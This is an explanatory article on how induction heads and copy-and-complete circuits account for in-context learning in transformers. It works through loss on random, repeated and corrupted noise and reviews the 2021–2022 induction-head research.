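# Copy-and-complete as an account of in-context learning, and why larger language models fit noisy contexts better

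## Random text, likelihood and learning from context

In-context learning is the improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from material in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The copy-and-complete account explains most of this improvement by one rule: if B came after A earlier in the text, predict B when A appears again. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, contain small circuits called induction heads that carry out this rule. On this account, looser versions of the rule, which also match similar tokens, explain most of the remaining improvement.

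In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) found that larger models assign higher likelihood even to sequences of wholly random tokens, which they attributed to copy-and-complete. The result is surprising because random text has no grammar, topic or facts, so knowing English better should not help a model predict it and might well hurt. Copying can explain the gain only if something in the random text repeats. Otherwise there is nothing to copy, and the gain must have another cause.

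### How a model scores text

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, either a word or a piece of one. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "un", "der" and "stand" as three separate tokens. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the tokens so far. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each of its tokens.

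The loss at a position, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9, so lower loss means higher likelihood. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) uses the same quantity as an effective count of the options open at a given point. A uniform guess over V tokens has perplexity V.

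The network turns the context into a list of numbers, and its final layer converts that list into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. If all the logits are equal, every token gets the same probability.

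Information from earlier tokens reaches the current position through attention heads. Each head brings forward a weighted mixture of the information at earlier positions, so any copying from the context has to go through these heads. Model size means the number of parameters, or learned weights. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the positions, and found that each doubling of the rest multiplied the loss on web text by about 0.95.

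### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for two different measurements. The older and more popular one is few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task and the model has to complete a new one. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave the model ten input-output pairs followed by a new input, and measured the share of outputs that were correct.

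The other measurement involves no task. Tokens late in a passage are easier to predict than tokens near its start, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured in-context learning by how much the loss drops between the 50th token and the 500th. They chose these positions more or less arbitrarily and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that loss falls roughly as a power of the token's position, and that larger models improve faster over the early tokens. In their models trained on 1,024-token contexts, larger models had lower loss at every position except the first, where there is no context to use.

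Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measurements depend on different attention heads, so evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

For purely random text, only the falling-loss measure makes sense. A model can start a random passage with the probabilities it would use for English, then shift towards a flatter distribution over the first few dozen tokens. Its loss then falls with position, which counts as in-context learning by this measure even if no pair of tokens ever appeared twice.

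### Five kinds of noise

Fresh noise is a run of independently drawn random tokens with no repeated stretch. A model fits it better by giving higher probability to tokens that nobody could have predicted, and it can do this only to a limited extent.

Repeated noise is a random sequence that appears again later in the same context. The first pass is as unpredictable as fresh noise. The second pass is fully predictable for any system that notices the repeat, so a better fit here can mean better copying and nothing else. Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 2B* (2024), a tutorial for a software library that exposes the insides of neural networks, demonstrates the jump with 20 random digits written out twice. On the first pass Gemma 2B, a model with two billion parameters, gave the correct digit a probability of about 5–10%, no better than a uniform guess among ten digits. Four digits into the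 repeat, the figure climbed to about 80–100%. (The tutorial uses digits because token numbers picked uniformly from the whole vocabulary tend to confuse the model.)

Repetition can greatly lower the average perplexity of random text. If a random sequence over 50,000 equally likely tokens is written out twice, a perfect copier has perplexity 50,000 on the first half and close to 1 on the second, which averages to about 224. If a study's random text contains unreported repeats, its results could therefore include a very large gain from copying.

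Corrupted text is ordinary text in which random tokens replace a stated share of the originals. If the share is 40%, the other 60% of the tokens still come from the original text. A larger model may predict these original tokens better while predicting the random ones no better, or even worse. Detecting this requires scoring the two groups separately, because the average loss combines them.

A wrong label is an error in a worked example, such as a prompt that marks "The soup was cold and greasy" as a positive review. Researchers usually score the model's answer to a new question, not the probability it assigned to the wrong label. A model that fits this noise better follows the false examples, so it gets more answers wrong when scored against the correct labels. Shuffled labels differ from consistently swapped ones, because a consistent swap is a rule that a model could learn.

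In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest case, a single stray token. They put the word "Calculator." before "The capital of Germany is" and measured how far the logit of "Calculator" rose compared with the same prompt on its own. A rise in a token's logit merely because the token appeared earlier is called contextual entrainment. A rise of 2 in one logit, with the others unchanged, multiplies that token's odds by about 7.4, which can still leave a very unlikely token very unlikely. This measures the noise's influence on a later prediction, and the likelihood of the noise does not enter into it either.

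A claim that larger models "fit noise better" could mean that they are better at predicting random tokens, recognizing repeated text or understanding damaged text, or that they are more likely to follow bad examples or repeat an irrelevant word. Copying plays a very different role in each case. For random text that doesn't repeat anything earlier in the context, a short mathematical argument settles much of the question.

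### The floor under fresh noise

Let each token x come from a fixed distribution q, independently of the tokens before it, and let the model's prediction at some position be p. The loss is −ln p(x), and averaging over the draw gives

expected loss = −Σ q(x) ln p(x).

Adding and subtracting ln q(x) inside the sum splits it in two:

expected loss = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) + Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q||p).

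The first term, H(q), is the entropy of the noise, which does not depend on the model's prediction p. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q||p), the extra loss from predicting p when the true distribution is q. It is never negative. Since ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, KL(q||p) is at least Σ [q(x) − p(x)], which is zero because both distributions sum to one. The divergence is zero only when p equals q. Because the draws are independent, all of this holds at every position, regardless of what came before.

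With 50,000 equally likely tokens, the entropy is ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. No model can average a lower loss than that on such noise, and a better model can only reduce the KL term. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the same identity for language models in general, with more parameters and more data shrinking the reducible part of the loss but not the entropy.

Splitting the loss into entropy and model error is hard on ordinary text, because nobody knows the exact entropy of English. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a given word does not show how much of it was avoidable. With artificial noise, the experimenter chooses the distribution q, so H(q) is known and any loss above it is the model's error.

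An untrained network predicts fresh, uniformly random tokens almost as well as possible, and training on English makes it worse at this. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) calculates that a freshly initialised network gives nearly uniform predictions. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of 15 bits (10.4 nats) per token, the lowest possible expected loss on such noise. The untrained network's loss is only 0.0031 nats higher.

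For example, suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens: "the", "dog", "barks" and "of". The last token was "the", and the next is random, with probability one quarter for each token.

| Prediction after "the" | P("dog") | P(each other token) | Expected loss on noise (nats) | KL term (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Leans towards English | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 0.43 | 6.1 |
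| Leans hard towards English | 0.97 | 0.01 | 3.46 | 2.08 | 32 |
| English, partly given up | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.44 | 0.05 | 4.2 |

If "dog" follows "the" 97% of the time in this toy language, the third row is the best possible predictor of real text, with a loss of 0.17 nats compared with 1.39 for the uniform guess. On noise, it is the worst of the four by a wide margin. If larger models were only better at English, they should therefore do worse on random tokens. To do well on both, a model has to use something like the third row when the context looks like language and something like the fourth when it does not.

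Real models show both patterns. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes using language models to compress files. The method uses about −log₂ p bits for a symbol of probability p, so the compressed size is the total loss in other units. Random bytes cannot be compressed on average, so the lowest possible average size is 100% of the original. Larger versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, came closer to this limit: 108.8% with 1 billion parameters, 101.6% with 7 billion and 100.8% with 70 billion. Among small transformers trained only on Wikipedia, the larger did worse, with 224.0% at 3.2 million parameters against 195.5% at 200,000. The Chinchilla figures are a slightly rough measure of the KL term because Delétang and colleagues had access to only the 100 most likely tokens at each position, but the trend with size is clear enough.

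*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) considers how far a similar improvement could go for images, using models trained on one collection and tested on another. It interprets the loss that would remain at unlimited scale as the entropy of the new images plus the KL divergence between the two collections. By the same reasoning, even a perfect model of web text would have a loss on noise above the noise's own entropy, because web text and noise have different distributions. The excess is probably modest after the first stretch of noise, because the web contains serial numbers, encoded files and broken tables, and once a passage looks like one of those, more junk is a sensible prediction.

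Larger models may also do better because they have more capacity to store and represent predictions spread over many tokens. Zucchet and colleagues showed that the number of contexts a network can handle falls in proportion to the number of tokens k that share the probability, and that the vector feeding the final layer has to grow in proportion to k. This could matter for noise drawn from a few thousand tokens out of 50,000, but it matters much less for noise over the whole vocabulary, which requires only equal logits that a network of any width can produce.

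Copying increases a model's loss on fresh noise drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model that would otherwise guess uniformly over 50,000 tokens moves a tenth of its probability onto whichever token followed the current one last time. That token is correct only once in 50,000 draws on average, and the model's expected loss rises by about 0.105 nats per token. If the noise comes from a small set, say a few hundred tokens that the model could not have known in advance, raising the probability of every token seen so far reduces the loss, because it narrows the guess to the tokens in use. The order in which those tokens appeared still doesn't help predict which one comes next.

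## 2021: the attention circuit that copies and completes

How much copying hurts prediction on fresh noise, and how much it helps on repeated noise, depends on what the copying circuit does when it finds a match and when it finds none. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked this out from the weights of very small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The models had at most two layers and no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of ordinary neurons that hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In the two-layer models, a first-layer head and a second-layer head together carried out the copy-and-complete rule. Elhage and colleagues named the second-layer head an induction head.

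### The circuit on five random tokens

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. The vector starts as a code for the token at that position. Attention heads read the vectors and add their outputs to them, so a later layer receives the original code plus everything earlier layers added. This running sum is called the residual stream.

A head computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It scores an earlier position by taking the dot product of the current position's query with the earlier position's key. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. Researchers can study this computation as two separate parts. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines how attending to a token affects the logits.

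Take the random sequence "rope seven plum gate seven". Copy-and-complete predicts "plum" next, because "plum" followed "seven" the first time.

| Position | Token | Previous-token head adds | Key matches the query "seven"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rope | (no earlier token) | no |
| 2 | seven | "rope" | no |
| 3 | plum | "seven" | yes |
| 4 | gate | "plum" | no |
| 5 | seven | "gate" | no |

The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends mainly to the position before and adds a code for that token to the current position. Position 3 then holds both its own token, "plum", and the token before it, "seven". The second need not overwrite the first, since the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions even in small models and a head typically uses 64 or 128 of them.

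The induction head in the second layer computes its keys from what the previous-token head added, so the key at position 3 encodes "seven" rather than "plum". Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for feeding an earlier head's output into a later head's keys. K-composition is central to the circuit because it shifts every key one place along. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values.

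Next comes prefix matching. The query at position 5 encodes the token there, "seven", and the score that position i gives to position j is

score(i, j) = tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁.

Here tᵢ is the token at position i, written as a vector with a one in that token's slot and zeros everywhere else, and W is a matrix with one entry for every pair of vocabulary tokens. If the entries for identical tokens are large and the others are close to zero, the score is high exactly where the token before position j matches the current token. In the example, this is true only at position 3. If that position scores 8 and the other four score 0, the head puts 99.9% of its attention on position 3. With the same scores in a context of 1,000 tokens, the share falls to 75%, because the 999 small terms add up. Reliable copying in long texts therefore requires a larger gap between the scores of matches and non-matches.

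The last step is copying. The value at position 3 comes from the token "plum", and the OV circuit turns it into a higher logit for "plum". This circuit also multiplies out to a matrix with one entry for every pair of tokens, or 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. In a copying head, the diagonal entries are mostly positive, so attending to a token raises that token's logit.

If the current token has not appeared before, no key matches, so the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

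Because 2.5 billion numbers are too many to inspect individually, Elhage and colleagues checked the theory with a summary statistic based on eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the OV matrix is a weighted mixture of tokens that the matrix maps to a multiple of the same mixture, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that the tokens in the mixture raise one another's logits. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. All the induction heads scored at the extreme positive end for both copying and matching. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. They also considered whether the check was circular, because they had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but strong K-composition could just as well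 have had the wrong sign.

They then ran the model on a sequence of uniformly random tokens, written out three times. Knowing which tokens usually follow which doesn't help a model on such text, so this is about the hardest test of the rule. The heads attended where the theory predicted.

A later correction fixed a bug that had affected the diagram of which heads feed into which. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Even in this tiny model, some of the matching uses more than one token of prefix.

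### Why one layer is not enough

A single head computes its score for position 3 from the vectors at positions 3 and 5. In the first layer, the vector at position 3 contains "plum" and nothing about the token before it. That preceding token determines whether position 3 is the right place to attend, so an earlier layer has to add information about it to the vector at position 3.

One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues examined a one-layer model in which 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads by the eigenvalue statistic. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one and raises their logits. The model learns in training which tokens are plausible, and their plausibility does not depend on what followed the current token earlier in the context. The head also cannot fully tailor the logits it raises to the current token. If it raises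 the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise that of "bay" after "keep … in". On random text, learned plausibility does not help predict the next token, but such a head can still raise the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned the informal argument into a theorem. In their version of the task, the model must output whatever followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. A one-layer transformer with h heads, m-dimensional vectors and p bits of precision can solve this task on sequences of length n only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to n.

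The proof uses two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i and wants to know her i-th bit. Alice may send him one message, and since she doesn't know i, the message needs at least k bits to guarantee that Bob can recover the bit he wants. The proof interleaves their information into one sequence, with Alice's bits in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before the i-th bit, zeros in the other odd positions and a second question mark at the end. A model that solves the induction task must output the i-th bit at the end, because that bit followed the earlier question mark. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the final position is one sum over positions divided by another, and both sums split into Alice's terms and Bob's terms. Alice can therefore send her subtotals, which take about hmp bits in all, and Bob can finish the calculation.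 Since her message needs at least k bits, hmp can't be much smaller than k.

Sanford and colleagues note that a two-layer model can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of n, provided the vocabulary is no larger than the sequence length. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports results consistent with this from training transformers on an artificial copying task. Single-layer models failed, while two-layer models developed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, both at the moment the loss dropped.

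### A second route, through positions

A different circuit can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of one in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 adds a code for each token's position to the residual stream, and attention heads can move that code like any other information.

In the five-token example, an early head at position 5 attends to the earlier "seven" at position 2 and copies its position code, but not the token. The induction head's query shifts this code forward by one, to 3, so the head attends to position 3 and copies "plum". This is Q-composition, because the earlier head feeds into the query and not the key. The shift is easy if the position codes are built from sine waves, because it is then a rotation, which a matrix can perform.

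This variant requires position codes that heads can copy from the residual stream, which many models lack. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied use positions only when computing queries and keys, as does the popular rotary method. *induction heads illustrated*, a walkthrough of both circuits, adds that Q-composition heads seem to form less easily. A transformer without such codes could in principle recompute positions and use them, but according to the walkthrough there is no known evidence that any does.

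The circuit also depends on the type of model. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. A blank has no current token to supply the query, so a first-layer head has to bring in the neighbouring token, and the induction head relies on both Q-composition and K-composition.

### Two definitions of an induction head

Since several circuits can produce the same copying, "induction head" has acquired two meanings. Under the mechanistic definition, which follows Elhage and colleagues, an induction head is the second head in the two-head circuit. Its keys come from a previous-token head, its QK circuit matches equal tokens, and its OV circuit copies. Showing that a head meets this definition requires analyzing the weights.

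Olsson and colleagues wanted to study models with MLPs and billions of parameters, whose weights they could not analyse in this way, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token last time and raises that token's logit. To test the first property, they repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged the head's attention to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. To test the second, they used 25 random tokens and measured what share of the head's total boost to those tokens' logits went to the token it was attending to. Both tests leave out the most common and least common tokens. The scores form a continuum, with a clear group of heads far above chance.

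Researchers still use essentially the same test. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a sequence of 60 random tokens written out twice. The token at position 75 is the same as the one at position 15, so an induction head should attend to position 16. Random tokens rule out the crude copying of one-layer models, in which a head happens to attend to a plausible next word.

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that people often slide from one definition to the other. They describe the two-head circuit, then cite evidence for the thesis, put forward by Olsson and colleagues in 2022, that induction heads account for most in-context learning. But that evidence concerns heads in large models that passed the behavioural test, and nobody had shown that those heads use the two-head circuit.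 The essay also objects that a good score on repeated random tokens reveals little about what a head does on ordinary text. Repetition is the only pattern in the random text, so a head that normally does something more complicated may just copy. For instance, some heads in GPT-2 small that move names around in sentences score in the top 10% on both tests. The essay also reports heads in the same model that score low even though they depend heavily on distant context.

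The behavioural definition is the relevant one for the likelihood of repeated noise, because it describes what heads do on that kind of text. The mechanism matters when the repeat is damaged, because the likelihood then depends on how many tokens the head matches and how exactly it matches them.

Redwood Research tested the simple mechanism in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, using a two-layer model without MLPs. The method replaces every input that is irrelevant under a hypothesis with the corresponding input from an unrelated text, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. On a selection of tokens after which induction tends to help, giving the induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Under the simple hypothesis, the query depends only on the current token, the key on the previous-token head and the value on the attended token.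 Keeping only those inputs recovered just 35% of the difference in loss. When each claim was tested separately, the recovery was 90% for values, 79% for keys and 51% for queries.

Letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, along with some other refinements, brought the figure to 76%. Also allowing for first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the same token brought it to between 86% and 91%, depending on how specific the hypothesis was. So the two-head account leaves out much of how even a two-layer model decides where to attend, though it describes the result better. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the induction head's attention with a rule that attends to an exact one-token match or, if there is none, to the first token. That recovered about 65% of the head's contribution, and adding two-token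 matches recovered another 10%.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, says only that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tried to check the mechanism directly by removing eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three open models. If induction heads in these models depend on previous-token heads, accuracy on an artificial induction test should then collapse. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero, whereas it was 4.40% after removing the same number of random heads. In OLMoE, it fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also lowered it to 1.30%. The results go in the predicted direction in all three models, but they are weak confirmation because accuracy started between 1% and 5% and so had little room to fall.

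### What copying predicts for noise

A simple mixture turns the circuit into numbers. Let p_prior be the model's prediction without copying, p_copy the prediction from copying alone and w the weight on copying, between 0 and 1:

p = (1 − w) p_prior + w p_copy.

This is a simplification, because real heads add to logits and do not average probabilities, but a change in probability is easy to convert to a change in logits. Copying over a whole vocabulary requires a much larger logit increase than copying digits. For a token to go from a probability of 1 in 50,000 to 0.9, its logit has to rise by about 13 relative to the others. For one of ten equally likely digits to reach 0.9, a rise of 4.4 is enough.

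On a repeated sequence of random tokens, drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, a model with a uniform prior has a loss of 10.8 nats per token on the first pass. On the second pass, p_copy puts all its probability on the correct token. With w = 0.9, the model gives that token a probability just over 0.9, and the loss is 0.105 nats. The first token of the second pass still has a loss of 10.8 nats, because the token before it has no earlier occurrence to copy from.

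Chance repeats slightly complicate the prediction in a long block. After 1,000 random tokens, the current token has about a 2% chance of having already occurred. During the second pass, such a token has two earlier successors, either of which could be copied. The task of Sanford and colleagues uses the most recent one, but trained models are less uniform. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, use different strategies when there are several candidates. If p_copy splits its probability evenly between two successors, the loss at that position is about 0.8 nats at w = 0.9. Matching two tokens of prefix removes nearly all of the ambiguity.

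On fresh noise, consider first a model that copies indiscriminately and spreads w = 0.1 evenly over all the tokens seen so far. After 1,000 draws, it has seen about 990 different tokens, or 2% of the vocabulary. Each of these now has a probability of 0.9/50,000 + 0.1/990, which is 5.95 times the uniform guess, and every unseen token has 0.9 times the uniform guess. The next token is a seen one 2% of the time, so the change in expected loss is

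−0.0198 × ln 5.95 + 0.9802 × (−ln 0.9) ≈ −0.035 + 0.103 ≈ 0.07 nats.

So copying makes the prediction worse, but by less as the model sees more of the vocabulary. After 10,000 tokens, the difference is about 0.02 nats.

Copying can lower the loss on random tokens if the model still puts most of its probability on English text. Suppose it gives every random token that appears the same tiny probability. Once its loss exceeds about 14.4 nats, which is 3.6 above the minimum, spreading a tenth of the probability over the tokens already seen lowers the loss. Even then, copying is a poor remedy, because at that break-even point spreading the same tenth over the entire vocabulary would save about 1.5 nats without tracking which tokens have appeared.

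An induction head is more selective than this, because it acts only after a match. On fresh noise with w = 0.9, a false match cuts the actual next token's probability to a tenth, which adds 2.3 nats to the loss. At the 1,000th token, this happens about 2% of the time, so the average increase is 0.05 nats.

The result is different when the noise uses a small vocabulary. A model that guesses uniformly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. If the noise uses only 300 of those tokens and all 300 have appeared, spreading w = 0.1 over them cuts the loss to 8.0 nats.

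Corruption gives a third set of predictions. Start with a random sequence written out twice, and replace each token in both copies with a new random one, independently, with probability 0.3. For one-token copying to succeed, the prefix and its successor must survive in both copies. That requires four survivals, with a probability of 0.7⁴ = 0.24. The prefix alone survives in both copies 49% of the time, so about half of all matches lead to the wrong token. (If the corruption happens first and the damaged text is then repeated word for word, copying works perfectly. The rule is indifferent to whether a token was ever part of a sensible text.)

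The table gives the resulting expected loss in nats per token, assuming a uniform prior over 50,000 tokens and a head that acts only after a one-token match. The column for exact repeats ignores accidental matches.

| Weight w after a match | Second pass, exact repeat | Fresh noise, around the 1,000th token | Second of two copies, each 30% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no copying) | 10.82 | 10.82 | 10.82 |
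| 0.5 | 0.69 | 10.83 | 8.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 10.87 | 8.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 10.91 | 9.38 |

Stronger copying always improves predictions on exact repeats but always worsens them on fresh noise. With corrupted copies, the best copying weight is 0.49, the share of matches that are correct, and a higher weight makes the predictions overconfident.

### Where model size comes in

These calculations do not include the number of parameters. A very small two-layer transformer can already carry out the rule, so the account predicts no difference between a model with a hundred million parameters and one with a hundred billion. Predicting an effect of size requires a further assumption about how copying changes as models grow.

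The most obvious explanation is that w rises with model size. Large models form many induction heads, and the heads' contributions to a logit add up. Individual heads copy imperfectly, which is unsurprising because each has only 64 or 128 numbers to convey which of 50,000 tokens it is copying. In the masked diffusion models of *Induction in Both Directions*, the weights of one induction head made the copied token the top choice for only about one in five tokens. A larger model could plausibly do better by combining more heads. But raising w from 0.9 to 0.99 helps only with the exact repeats in the table. If only w rose, larger models would do worse on fresh noise.

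The head might also match more loosely. Suppose a match on any one of the last three tokens is enough for it to find the right place. In the corrupted copies, at least one of the three survives in both copies 87% of the time, and the successor survives in both 49% of the time, so copying succeeds at 42% of positions instead of 24%. Even looser matching couldn't raise this above 49%, because a token that changed between the copies is unpredictable. On fresh noise, looser matching produces more accidental matches, which raise the loss.

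Larger models might also require a longer match before copying. At the 1,000th token of fresh noise, the chance that the last two tokens have already appeared together in that order is below one in a million, compared with 2% for a single token. So a head that requires a two-token match avoids almost all the false alarms, but it also misses more of the damaged repeats, succeeding at 0.7⁶, or 12%, of positions.

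Evidence from ordinary text gives little support to the idea that copying strengthens with model size. Olsson and colleagues found that the loss falls by roughly 0.4 nats between the 50th and the 500th token in all their models with more than one layer, whatever their size, up to 13 billion parameters. Most of the larger models' advantage appears within the first ten tokens, where there is hardly anything to copy. Larger models start from a lower loss, though, so the same reduction may be harder for them to achieve.

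Under these assumptions, copying can barely help a model predict uniform fresh noise. A larger model that copies more cautiously can gain at most the loss it avoids from false matches. Around the 1,000th token, this is 0.05 nats per token if the smaller model uses w = 0.9, and 0.09 if it uses w = 0.99. A bigger improvement with model size would have to come from a better prior or from repeats in the supposedly random text.

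## 2022: the case that copying explains most in-context learning

The two-head circuit copies exact tokens, but much of what a large model does with its prompt, such as continuing a translation, involves no exact repeat. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that heads in large models also follow a looser rule, [A*][B*] … [A] → [B], where A* and B* are similar to A and B in the model's internal representation. If B* followed A* earlier in the text, the model predicts B after A. For example, if A is an English word and A* is its French translation, the head attends to the word after A* and raises the probability of that word's English translation.

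Olsson and colleagues compare this to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts a new case from the most similar known one. They hypothesise that induction heads, using either the exact rule or the looser one, produce most of the in-context learning in large transformers. They measure in-context learning by how much the loss falls between the 50th token and the 500th. The looser rule makes the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to refute, because "similar" could cover almost any use of an earlier passage.

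The evidence comes from 34 transformers, each trained once. Six were general research models at Anthropic, the AI company where the work took place, and had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The other 28 had one to six layers. Olsson and colleagues described their evidence as preliminary and indirect, and graded each of their six arguments by kind of model. The table gives their grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning. A dash means they gave no grade.

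| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| 2. Making induction easier to learn shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
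| 4. Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| 5. The known mechanism should help, and could generalise | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The weaker claim, that induction heads contribute at least something to in-context learning, got an overall grade of strong for both kinds of small model and medium for large ones.

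### An abrupt change early in training

Every model with more than one layer went through what Olsson and colleagues call a phase change. Before it, the loss at token 500 of the context was less than 0.15 nats lower than at token 50. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Heads that passed the behavioural test for induction appeared during the change, and the training loss, which otherwise flattened out steadily, showed a visible bump. None of this happened in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier noticed a lump in their loss trend between one-layer and two-layer models, and Olsson and colleagues think induction heads may explain it.

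The window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, a range that *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives in late 2026. Olsson and colleagues put it at 1 to 3 billion in their notes on the small models. No scheduled adjustment to the training settings explained the timing, and small models trained only on books went through the same change.

More than three quarters of the final in-context learning appeared in this window, but induction heads may not account for all of it. With only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, a coincidence in timing is weak evidence. The two developments could also have a common cause. The model may first learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads and many other circuits possible. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* still calls the timing an "interesting coincidence" in its abstract.

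An experiment with a very small model supports the causal reading. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer, trained on an artificial task, whose behaviour can be summarised in 19 numbers. Three of them grew large during training and together formed an induction head, whose emergence drove the drop in loss. When the researchers let training change only those three, the head still emerged, and slightly sooner. So an induction head can cause such a drop by itself, at least on a task it can solve alone. On ordinary text, other mechanisms are more likely to contribute.

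### Changing the keys and removing heads

An induction head needs keys that hold information about the preceding token, which normally takes an extra layer. Olsson and colleagues supplied this information directly in what they call smeared-key models. Each head replaces the key at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁.

Each head learns its own share s, between 0 and 1. If induction heads cause the phase change, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through it, and a two-layer model with smeared keys should do so earlier than usual. Both predictions were correct. If induction had been only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should have come early and the rest at the usual time.

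This is better evidence than a correlation, but it comes from models with one or two layers. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. A bigger model could still develop other mechanisms, or switch to them later in training.

The strongest evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from the small models one at a time, at many points in training, more than 50,000 times in total. For each removal, they first ran the model to record where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads' attention patterns kept as recorded, so the removal changed what later heads copied but not where they attended.

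In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Anything these models learn from context has to come through an attention head, because the only path that bypasses the heads depends on the current token alone. In a two-layer model, the only other heads that could explain the learning are crude copying heads, but one-layer models have those too and show no comparable gain.

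Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score. The likely reason is that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context. When the model gets worse at using general knowledge, the context can contribute more to the prediction. The score can therefore go up even if the model has become worse overall and no better at copying.

The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because a head may matter only through its effect on an MLP. Also, when two heads do the same job, removing only one can make both seem less important than they are. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the six larger models, since the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size. Later researchers did remove copying heads from large models.

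### Heads that translate and sort

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples. They chose three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that pass the test on repeated random tokens and examined their behavior on other text. One head copies literally and, given the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, helps the model repeat names and phrases such as "a small son".

Another head helps with translation. When the prompt contains the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, so its attention moves out of sequence where the word order differs. It doesn't always raise the logit of the right word directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

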